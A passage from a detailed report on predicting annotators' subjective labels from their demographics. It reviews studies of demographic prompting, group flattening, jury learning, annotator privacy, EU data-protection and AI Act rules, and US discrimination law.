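That remedy doesn't help in the irony example, because everyone in A has the same probability on a given reply. The program would have to pick 45 of every 100 people arbitrarily, and would again be right 50.5% of the time. It could match A's overall rate by labelling only the most ironic-looking texts "ironic" for that group, but it would still predict the same label for everyone in A on any one text.

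### What remains when a model outputs probabilities

If the model outputs 0.45 and 0.55 instead of labels, the predicted difference stays at 10 points, and the soft label for a mixed group of annotators is correct. The ecological fallacy remains, though, because the model also predicts 0.45 for a member of A who calls nearly everything ironic.

The rates may also be several points off for a group as small as MultiPICo's 13 Black annotators. A group whose true rate is 50% could appear in the data at 45%, and a model that chose the more likely label would then predict the same label for every member of the group because of who happened to be recruited.

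With probabilities, a platform that hides comments from users who would probably find them offensive still has to either hide or show each comment. With a cut-off at 50%, it would hide the comment from everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the 10-point difference would again become 100 points. Hiding the comment from a random 45% of A would preserve the group's rate but would treat people with identical profiles differently for no reason.

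### Associations from labels and associations from pretraining

In a trained classifier, the link between group and label comes largely from the annotators in the dataset. There may be few of them, but a researcher can compare the predicted rates with the recorded ones to check whether the model exaggerates the link.

A language model can also predict a rating without any annotators' labels. For example, a researcher can write "the annotator is a 30-year-old woman from India" in the prompt and ask how this person would rate the text. The model's associations with that description then come from pretraining and later general training. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) points out that online text rarely states who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, the writer may well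 be an outsider. A model can therefore learn what other people write about Indian women instead of how Indian women judge a text.

To check such a prediction, the researcher needs labels from Indian women, which the prompt was meant to replace. Training on annotators' labels helps, as Orlikowski and colleagues found when they compared prompted and fine-tuned models, but it requires the same data.

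### Early tests of demographic prompting

In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested 17 language models on seven datasets, adding profiles with up to five attributes (gender, race, age, education and political affiliation) to the prompts. In the most extreme case, adding a profile changed more than 80% of a model's predictions. None of the changes occurred in every model, so they depended on the model at least as much as on the person described.

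Beck and colleagues found that the two best models predicted an annotator's label 1 to 4 percentage points more accurately when the prompt included that person's real profile. Gains on aggregated labels reached 8 points. But five of the seven datasets had no annotator profiles, so the researchers used profiles of people who had labelled a different dataset. Even with these substitute profiles, OPT-IML's accuracy rose by 5 and 6 points on two of the five.

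These borrowed profiles act as a shuffled control, so the gain must come from something else. One possible source is the majority vote that Beck and colleagues took over predictions from several prompts, since voting can cancel out errors even when the profiles are irrelevant. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also altered up to 35% of predictions.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have also failed to give consistent results. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) asked nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, questions such as "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Naming the group brought GPT-3.5's offensiveness ratings closer to those of Black annotators but made no difference to GPT-4's. For politeness, it moved both models' ratings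 further from those of Black annotators.

When the prompt named no group, all nine models' predictions were closer to the ratings of white annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Part of this gap may arise because the smaller groups in POPQUORN have fewer ratings per text, which makes their averages noisier and any model seem further from them. For example, if individual ratings vary around a group's average with a standard deviation of one point, a perfect prediction of that average differs from a single rating by 0.8 points on average, but from the mean of six ratings by only 0.33. Occhipinti and colleagues accounted for this in a later study of 23 models. The gaps shrank, but models tuned to follow instructions remained closest to white annotators.

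### Why more attributes can make agreement worse

If a model accurately represented how background shapes judgement, a fuller annotator profile should improve its predictions. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested this in 2026 with every combination of the available attributes on five tasks, using five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with human labels by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

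On toxicity, Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Three other models also improved with one to three attributes, but no model did best with all eight. On politeness, four of the five models did best without a profile. Adding race reduced Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

The best short profiles score higher partly because there are more short profiles to try. Eight attributes form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, and the best of 56 scores will usually beat a single score even if all profiles are equally useful. This can't explain why adding race harmed politeness predictions, or why performance peaked with fewer than four attributes even though sets of four allow more combinations (70).

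Across 25 model-task pairs, Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how much an attribute matters to human annotators and how much it helps in a prompt. So evidence that age affects people's ratings doesn't show that adding age to the prompt will improve predictions.

### Exaggerated, invented and reversed differences

Occhipinti and colleagues measured how much a demographic profile shifts a model's average rating and how much that group's ratings actually differ from other annotators' ratings. The table uses their figures to compare pairs of groups on a scale from 0 to 1. Base models have only been pretrained, while instruction-tuned models have been trained further to follow requests.

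| Task and groups compared | Real difference | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus white | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus white | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus white | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus white | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |

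The instruction-tuned models exaggerated the racial difference in offensiveness ratings by about half. They also predicted higher offensiveness ratings for women than for men, although the real women and men hardly differed. For politeness, they reversed the difference between Black and white annotators.

Two of the five differences are nearly right, which makes the method harder to use safely because users can't tell from a prediction whether the model has reproduced a difference, exaggerated it or made it up. Base models came much closer on offensiveness, so pretraining can't be the only source of the exaggeration. Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a likely cause.

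Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator made its distribution of offensiveness ratings less similar to that of real Black annotators than giving it no profile did. Similarity fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.087 for Black women, the largest drop in the study. By contrast, profiles of white people and of men slightly improved similarity when averaged over the three tasks.

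### How groups become flat

A model can predict a group's average rating correctly and still misrepresent the group by leaving out the disagreement among its members. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of an angry comment about laws on what women may do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the most offensive rating. Given a woman's profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the two most offensive ratings. Given a man's profile, it put only 12% on "not offensive at all", although the four men who rated the comment gave it the same average rating as the women.

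Wang and colleagues tested flattening more broadly. They asked 3,200 people in the United States and four language models to answer open questions, and compared 100 answers per group across 16 identities. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than the people did by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of them. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, turned the answers into nonsense before they became as varied as the people's.

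They attribute the flattening to training that rewards likely text. But the usual pretraining objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when a model reproduces the full distribution of answers, including rare ones, so it shouldn't by itself erase minority views. Instruction tuning is again the more likely cause. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how widely models spread their probability over the five ratings, on a scale from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (spread evenly). Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27.

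Wang and colleagues also found that models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it stressed that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. This effect did not appear in their annotation tasks, such as rating toxicity, because identity made little difference to the answers of either people or models. Their evidence of misportrayal is therefore more about opinions and experiences than labels, but they found flattening on every question.

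Surveys show that when models understate the variation within groups, the differences between groups look larger. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles but 60–69% of the variation in models' answers. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance in models' answers as in people's.

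*When Synthetic Users Fail* interprets its result as caricature, in which models exaggerate the differences between groups. Much of the result could also arise because the models' answers vary too little within each group. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the standard deviation of one model's answers was typically 0.49 times that of people's answers, so the variance was about a quarter as large. If a group difference that explained 10% of the human variance stayed the same size while the total variance shrank that much, it would explain about 42%. Differences 20–30% larger than the real ones would be enough to explain 60–69%. The calculation mixes figures from different surveys and models, so it shows only that group differences can explain a large share of the variance even if models don't greatly exaggerate the gaps between group averages.

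Adding randomness is a poor remedy for stereotyped predictions. Bang and colleagues found that higher temperature, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories weakened the link between identity and opinion. But on one model, Qwen, the simulated people also became inconsistent, with answers ten days apart agreeing only 33–59% as well as real people's do. Such inconsistent answers don't represent a real minority within a group, whose members hold their views from one day to the next.

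### Two kinds of harm in content moderation

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, distinguishes between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists.

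A filter that gives higher toxicity scores to tweets with features of African-American English causes representational harm, because it treats a community's way of speaking as offensive. The harm becomes allocational when a platform uses the scores to remove posts. The people who wrote them lose an audience, and some may also lose customers or a way to organise.

Members of targeted groups use reclaimed slurs among themselves as a sign of solidarity. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) describe how filters flag these uses as hate speech and suppress the people the rules were meant to protect. They asked 21 members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge tweets containing slurs against their own group. Agreement was close to chance, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.06 to 0.21.

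The sample is small, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that it represents anyone else. But the disagreement within it is a reason for caution about replacing the filter with a "Black annotator" feature. If six Black annotators hardly agree about a word, a single prediction for all of them will be wrong for many.

Demographic features can also harm readers. Suppose a platform hides a comment from users it predicts will be offended, and 45% of group A would be. A model that outputs the more likely label predicts "not offensive" for everyone in the group. The 45% then get no protection, which is an allocational harm, and the system treats the whole group as hard to offend, which is a representational harm. Error rates don't measure either harm. Blodgett and colleagues found a similar gap in the literature, where 30 papers gave allocational harm as a motivation but only four proposed a way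 to measure or reduce it.

### The case for deciding whose judgements count

Leaving demographics out does not make a classifier neutral, because a majority vote reflects the most common view in the annotator pool, which is 74% white in the Kumar toxicity data. If a comment insults a small group and only its members recognise the insult, they are outvoted. The classifier then applies the result to millions of comments, although nobody has openly decided to discount those people's judgement.

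The usual checks don't catch this. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator. In its simulation of a larger and a smaller group, a model that ignored the smaller group passed. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if the model's labels were less noisy than the humans'.

*Jury Learning* lets a developer fill the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The program selects matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the ratings. It repeats this with 100 different sets of jurors and reports the median result, along with how often juries of the same composition would have reached a different decision. The developer can reserve seats for women when a comment concerns women,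 and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

In one study, 16 online moderators composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's mix of annotators. These juries changed an average of 13.6% of the classifications, mostly on comments that had already divided annotators. The paper recommends that organisations publish the juries they use, so that users can challenge the juries' composition as lawyers challenge the selection of jurors.

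The jury design can also be defended well against the charge of stereotyping, because each juror is a real annotator whose own ratings the model has learned from. Two Black women on a jury can therefore receive different predictions. Group membership determines who may sit on the jury but does not by itself determine how they vote. This is far better than prompting a language model to predict what "a Black woman" thinks.

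### Whether a jury needs predicted opinions

The aim of stating openly whose judgements count can be separated from the method of predicting each juror's opinion. Suppose a developer wants group g to have a share π_g of the influence, and the group supplied a share q_g of the labels. The developer can train an ordinary text-only classifier and multiply the loss on each label by π_g / q_g. If the groups labelled comparable texts and the loss is squared error, the best prediction for text x is

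f(x) = Σ π_g μ_g(x),

where μ_g(x) is the average rating that group g would give the text. A jury with the same composition has the same expected average. The weighted classifier can therefore aim at the jury's verdict without predicting what any person thinks, and the developer can publish the weights just as easily as a list of seats.

If Black annotators are 13% of the pool and the developer wants them to have half the influence, each of their labels gets a weight of about 3.8 and every other label about 0.57. This makes the result noisier because it depends more heavily on fewer people. By the standard formula for weighted samples, the effective sample size falls to about 45% of the original number of labels.

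Unlike this classifier, predicted jurors let a developer try a different jury without retraining and see who is likely to object to a particular comment. That matters most to someone who doesn't yet know that a group disagrees. *Jury Learning* makes this point against simply collecting new data, and adds that new datasets are expensive and that the right mix of people changes with the topic.

But predicted jurors can't stand in for people who are missing from the data. The program rejects jury compositions for which the dataset has too few annotators, and *Jury Learning* had to drop an average of 4% of the moderators' juror specifications for this reason. People with the rarest combinations of identities are the most likely to be missing, so a platform that wants their views still has to recruit them.

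Recruiting people to judge comments is affordable for a limited number of decisions. Chance and colleagues paid $45 for a task with 100 texts per slur, or about $0.45 a text. At that rate, twelve people's judgements of one comment would cost about $5.40, 1,000 disputed comments $5,400, and a million $5.4 million. A platform could use a classifier for most comments and send appeals and close cases to a recruited panel, whose members can discuss a case, explain their votes and change their minds. Predicted jurors don't do these things, and *Jury Learning* excludes deliberation from its model.

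The best objection to recruiting is that the targets of abuse would have to read more of it. Wang and colleagues accept that simulating people is sometimes justified when it spares them distress or when a study would otherwise be too expensive, and they consider annotation one of the less harmful uses of simulation. If no member of a group is available, a model's guess may also be better than that of a moderator from outside the group. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people were noticeably less accurate when they predicted the judgements of the other gender, especially women predicting men, while a language model's error stayed about the same for both. The comparison covers only men and women, though, who are among the easiest groups to recruit.

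## Privacy, consent and anti-discrimination law

A recruited panel and a predicted jury both require records of people's ethnicity, gender or politics. Researchers collect them from annotators, who are usually paid and have agreed to take part in a study. A company that deploys a demographic model also needs these records from its users, who may only want to read and post comments.

### How a released profile identifies an annotator

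Dataset creators normally replace annotators' names with codes, but this doesn't make the data anonymous. Suppose a colleague of F, the invented annotator from the earlier examples, knows that F labelled replies for irony, and also knows her age, birthplace, nationality and country of residence. If only one profile in the released file matches, the colleague can use its code to find every label F gave, along with any recorded attributes the colleague didn't already know.

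A stranger would find it harder to identify F, because a profile that is unique in the dataset may fit many people outside it. If 200 people in Germany share F's profile, a stranger who guesses among them has a 0.5% chance of naming F.

Annotators whose birthplace is rare in a dataset are easier to identify. The MultiPICo tables that Sanghani and colleagues published include 18 annotators who are each the only one born in their country or territory, such as Haiti, Somalia or Yemen. Someone who knows that one of these people took part can find their profile from birthplace alone.

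Labels can identify a person even in a file without demographics. Each MultiPICo reply has about five labels, so anyone who knows that an annotator judged a given reply can narrow the 506 annotators to about five. Knowing a second reply may be enough to identify that annotator. In the EXIST sexism data, every annotator labelled exactly the same tweets as five others, so knowing which tweets someone labelled never narrows the search below six people. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified people in an anonymised release of Netflix film ratings by matching it with public reviews. Nobody seems to have published a similar attack on an annotation dataset, so its chances of success are unknown.

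A successful match could harm the annotator. Profiles in Measuring Hate Speech and the Kumar toxicity data include sexuality and political ideology, so an employer who recognised an employee from their age, gender and education could learn both. The labels also show what the person thinks of particular racist or sexist posts. They are a weaker guide to general political views, since conservatism explained only about 14% of the variance in ratings of anti-Black posts in the study by Sap and colleagues.

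### What dataset creators should release

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) urge dataset creators to release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously. They recommend adding demographics only "when viable to do so responsibly", but don't define what that requires. They also want creators to document how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned texts to them.

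Their own analysis shows both the value and the drawbacks of releasing demographics. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, average agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. Finding this gap required data on race, but its statistical significance is uncertain because the published test implies 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators.

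Prabhakaran and colleagues left out annotators from groups with fewer than 50 members, including two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators and one person with a non-binary gender identity. These people are the easiest to identify, and there are too few of them to show how their groups label, so publishing their exact categories exposes them without helping anyone study those groups.

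Dataset creators can merge rare categories, replace countries with regions, or give full profiles only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Putting each attribute in a separate file with different annotator codes would not work if every file also contained the labels, because the set of texts that an annotator judged would link the files again.

### Consent and withdrawal

Recruitment platforms such as Prolific ask workers about their background in advance, so that researchers can select participants and download the answers along with their study data. A worker may therefore have stated her ethnicity long before she saw the irony task. Agreeing to share that answer with researchers is not the same as agreeing to have it published alongside her labels or used with them in a commercial model.

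The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific and informed. Recital 33 lets people consent to an area of scientific research when researchers can't yet state the exact purpose. A consent form that mentions research on irony might cover a university's classifier but would hardly cover a company's moderation product. Sawkar and colleagues warn that using annotator demographics in real systems could create privacy and fairness risks.

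The sarcasm corpus's "unknown" category for gender includes annotators who revoked their consent. The table by Sanghani and colleagues lists 17 people in that category, although its percentages imply about 24. The table doesn't show how many of them revoked consent, or whether they withdrew only their profiles or their labels too. If their labels stayed in the training data, the model still learned from people who had withdrawn part of their consent.

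Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. An annotator who withdraws consent can demand erasure if no other legal basis for processing remains, except where erasure would make research impossible or seriously impair it. A dataset creator can delete the annotator's data from the next version, but not from copies that others have downloaded.

Deleting a person's data from a trained model is harder. If the model has a separate vector for each annotator, the developer can delete that vector, but training on the person's labels also changed weights that the model uses for everyone. An average MultiPICo annotator supplied about 186 of 94,000 labels, or 0.2%, so one person's influence on the shared weights is usually small, but only retraining without those labels is certain to remove it.

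An annotator who is the only member of a category, like the one Yemeni national in MultiPICo, has much more influence on a model's predictions for that category. Anyone with access to McMaster's nationality-only model could compare its predictions for "Yemen" with those for other nationalities and estimate how readily this person calls replies ironic. They could do this even if the dataset stayed private.

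In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to assess each case. No court or authority appears to have decided whether an annotator who withdraws can require a developer to retrain a label-prediction model.

Under an October proposal from EU governments, a company that found sensitive data in its training data would have to delete it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, an earlier draft gave re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort. The October proposal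 covers only sensitive data that enters the training data incidentally, not an ethnicity column that researchers collected on purpose. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

### Asking users or guessing

A service that deploys a model using ethnicity must obtain this information for each user. If the service asks, some people will refuse or answer falsely, so it also needs a model that works without the information. It could instead infer ethnicity from a name, photograph, location or writing style, but wrong guesses can cancel out the benefit of including ethnicity.

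Suppose two equally large groups differ by d in their average rating of a text. A text-only model predicts the midpoint, so the group difference adds d²/4 to its squared error. Now suppose the service guesses each user's group with accuracy a and predicts that group's average. A correct guess removes the added error, while a wrong guess raises it to d². The average is

(1 − a)d²,

which is lower than d²/4 only if a is above 0.75. Below that accuracy, guessing a user's ethnicity makes predictions worse than ignoring it.

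The service can allow for wrong guesses by reducing the predicted difference between the groups to (2a − 1)d. It then achieves a fraction (2a − 1)² of the gain possible with correct ethnicity data.

| Accuracy of the guess | Gain kept if the service treats guesses as true | Gain kept if it allows for wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 64% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% |
| 75% | 0% | 25% |
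| 70% | −20% | 16% |

To make this adjustment, the service must know how accurate its guesses are, so it still has to ask at least some users for their ethnicity. The gain is also small even with self-reported demographics, as Cai and Zafarani found for new annotators with their gated model.

Errors are more common among people whom the service assigns to a small group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users belong to a minority, and the service correctly identifies 80 of them but wrongly assigns 10% of the other 900 to the same group. It then assigns 170 people to the minority, 90 of whom (53%) do not belong to it.

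Inferring users' demographics is also more intrusive than asking for them, because users may not know about the guess and so can't refuse or correct it. The service creates a sensitive record that the user never supplied, and someone could steal it or a government could demand it. Even a wrong guess can be dangerous if it places someone in a persecuted group. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data such as facial images, with limited exceptions.

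### Ethnic origin and nationality under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", political opinions, religious beliefs and several other kinds of sensitive information, unless an exception applies. Researchers may be able to rely on explicit consent, or on EU or national laws that permit scientific research with safeguards. A company that uses ethnicity to personalise a filter would normally need its users' explicit consent, and their acceptance of its general terms of service would not be enough.

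Article 9 of the GDPR also covers inferred ethnicity. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article covers information that reveals a sensitive attribute indirectly, such as a partner's name that could reveal someone's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a service can't avoid Article 9 by pointing out that its guesses are often wrong.

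Article 9 doesn't list nationality, and nationality alone often reveals little about ethnic origin, since Brazilian and British nationals belong to many ethnic groups. It reveals more when combined with a name, birthplace or first language. For example, a German national who was born in Syria and speaks Kurdish as a first language is probably Kurdish. The 2022 ruling suggests that Article 9 can cover such a combination even though it lists none of those facts. The case for applying Article 9 is strongest when a service uses nationality specifically to infer ethnicity.

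The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided when nationality falls under Article 9 of the GDPR. The closest guidance is *Jyske Finans* (2017), an EU equality law case in which the Court held that country of birth alone doesn't establish a person's ethnic origin.

Even when Article 9 doesn't apply, a company needs a legal basis for using nationality and must use it fairly. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using nationality as an indicator in a system that flagged childcare benefit applications as high-risk. The authority called this use discriminatory. The case is a close precedent for using nationality as an input feature, although losing a benefit is much more serious than having a comment hidden.

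The GDPR applies to annotator data only if the data is personal. In September 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed that data in which codes replace names is still personal in some circumstances, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Under the EU governments' October 2026 proposal, such data would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone, as Cornelißen explains, but it would become personal again if that recipient passed it to someone who can identify people. The proposal would give little protection to researchers who publish a dataset openly, because people who can identify an annotator, such as F's colleague, could download it.

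### The AI Act's exception for bias

The AI Act contains a separate exception that allows some processing of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for selecting job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to those that provide or use other AI systems and models. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so only this extension could cover it.

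Processing sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" for finding or correcting bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict and document access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

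A moderation company could plausibly use Article 4a to test its filter. It could record the ethnicity of a panel of users, compare error rates between groups, retrain the filter and delete the records. It couldn't use Article 4a to publish annotators' ethnicity, because the data must not reach other parties.

Using ethnicity as a permanent input feature fits the exception poorly. The model would need each user's ethnicity for as long as it ran, usually to make its predictions more accurate rather than to correct bias.

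A harder case is a service that hides posts with a toxicity score above 0.7, but raises the threshold to 0.8 for Black authors because its classifier overrates the toxicity of African-American English. The service could argue that the higher threshold corrects this bias. But retraining the classifier might correct it without storing anyone's ethnicity, and the duty to delete the data suggests that lawmakers had a temporary use in mind. In January 2026, EU data protection authorities recommended limiting the exception to what is strictly necessary and clearly defining its scope, National Law Review reports. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether Article 4a can cover an input feature or a permanent threshold.

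The AI Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The GDPR still applies to them, so a university that trains an irony classifier on annotators' ethnicity needs a legal basis under Article 9 even if it never deploys the model.

EU equality law would also be an obstacle to the two thresholds. Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits less favourable treatment because of ethnic origin in services available to the public, but allows positive action. It expressly does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have applied it to automated moderation.

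### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. In an employment case, the employer must show that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. The workers can still win if the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve it equally well.

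The moderation service with two thresholds treats authors differently because of race. It hides a white author's post that scores 0.75 but would leave the same post up if the author were Black. Good intentions may not excuse this. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), an employment case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court held that a benign motive doesn't make an explicitly discriminatory policy neutral.

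Using a group average to make decisions about individuals may be unlawful even when the average is accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held that this true generalisation did not justify charging an individual woman more, since she might not live longer. Predicting a person's label from a group average is open to a similar objection. Since 1991, federal law has also prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race in employment tests.

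Those rules apply to employment. For a moderation service, the most relevant federal law is probably Section 1981, which guarantees equal rights to make and enforce contracts regardless of race. A user whose post was hidden would have to show that the terms of service are a contract and that hiding the post impaired their rights under it. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably violated Section 1981, so the statute can also apply to measures intended to help a disadvantaged group.

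The service could also invoke Section 230, which protects online services from many claims over their moderation decisions. A federal court relied on it in 2015 to dismiss a discrimination claim against Facebook for blocking a Sikh group's page in India. In *Newman v. Google* (2023), YouTube creators alleged that the platform's moderation discriminated by race, and another court dismissed their claims because they had not made the allegation plausible. No reported decision appears to involve a service that openly set its moderation threshold by ethnicity.

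Disparate impact becomes relevant if the service uses a cutoff of 0.7 for everyone. Suppose this neutral rule hides 12% of harmless posts by Black authors and 6% of those by other authors. Under a disparate impact law, the service would have to justify its filter, and the affected authors could propose a retrained classifier as a less discriminatory alternative.

Probably no federal disparate impact law covers such a filter. Section 1981 prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal law on public accommodations lists places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and several courts have held that online services are not among them. In 2017, a federal appeals court left open whether that law allows disparate impact claims. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, although it couldn't repeal the statutes that allow them.

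Nationality raises a separate question, because US law usually distinguishes national origin from citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the ban on national-origin discrimination in employment doesn't by itself prohibit discrimination based on citizenship. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination on either basis and applies to online businesses, but claims under it generally require intentional discrimination.

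A service that tries to correct an unequal impact can itself commit disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded a promotion test because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A moderation service could reduce this risk by giving more weight to Black annotators' labels in training and then applying the same classifier and threshold to everyone, which would not require knowing any user's ethnicity. However, no court appears to have decided whether weighting training labels by annotators' race is disparate treatment.

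## Rating history, attitudes and values instead of demographics

A service that doesn't want to record ethnicity or nationality can still learn how a user judges texts, most directly from the user's earlier labels. In the 2025 experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues, annotator IDs improved predictions much more than demographic attributes did, but IDs work only for people in the training data. A model that takes earlier labels as input can use them for anyone who has supplied a few. Researchers have also tried questionnaires about attitudes, written descriptions of a person's values, and groups of people who label alike.

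### Earlier ratings on the toxicity data

Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) make the closest comparison with demographics in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*. For the Kumar toxicity data, they combined the text of each new comment with written descriptions of different combinations of the annotator's demographics, earlier ratings and answers to the survey that Fleisig and colleagues had also used. An OpenAI embedding model converted this text into a vector, and a small trained network predicted the rating from it. They also prompted Mistral and GPT-3.5 with the same information. The table shows the mean absolute error.

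| Information besides the comment | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Small embedding model | Large embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| History | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Demographics and history | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| History and survey | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
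| Predicted demographics, history and survey | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| True demographics, history and survey | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

In Jaggi and colleagues' results, history reduced every model's error two to three times as much as demographics did. Adding demographics to the history then made all four models worse, by 0.02 or 0.03, although the researchers write that demographics improve on history alone.

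They also trained a model to guess each annotator's demographics from the history and survey answers, and used the guesses in place of the true attributes. The results were nearly as good for three of the four models, which they take as a sign that survey answers already capture the useful part of demographics. However, the guesses can't add information to the history and survey answers they were computed from. A simpler explanation is that demographics add little once a model has both. The exception is the large embedding model, whose error was 0.05 lower with true demographics than with predicted ones.

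Rating history helped less when a model used it to learn a separate vector for each annotator. The model's error was about 0.80, against 0.81 for its baseline. *Jury Learning* had reached an error of 0.61 with learned vectors on the same dataset, so the small gain is probably due to this particular design or its training.

### Earlier labels as examples in a prompt

The two highest-ranked systems in the 2025 shared task both gave a language model some of the annotator's earlier labels. Sorensen and Choi fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on sequences of labels, each from one person, so the model could learn to infer a person's habits from examples. At prediction time, the prompt contained any available demographics, as many randomly chosen labels as fitted into 3,000 tokens, and the new text. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o without further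 training and gave it ten earlier labels per annotator and no demographics.

The table shows errors on individual labels, including two versions of Sorensen and Choi's system with less information in the prompt.

| Dataset | Most frequent label | Sorensen and Choi | Without demographics | With only one example | Ignatev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.300 |
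| Sarcasm | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 | 0.172 |
| Paraphrase | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 | 0.134 |
| Inference | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 | 0.228 |

Sorensen and Choi's system ranked first on irony and sarcasm and second on the other two datasets. Ignatev and colleagues ranked second on all four.

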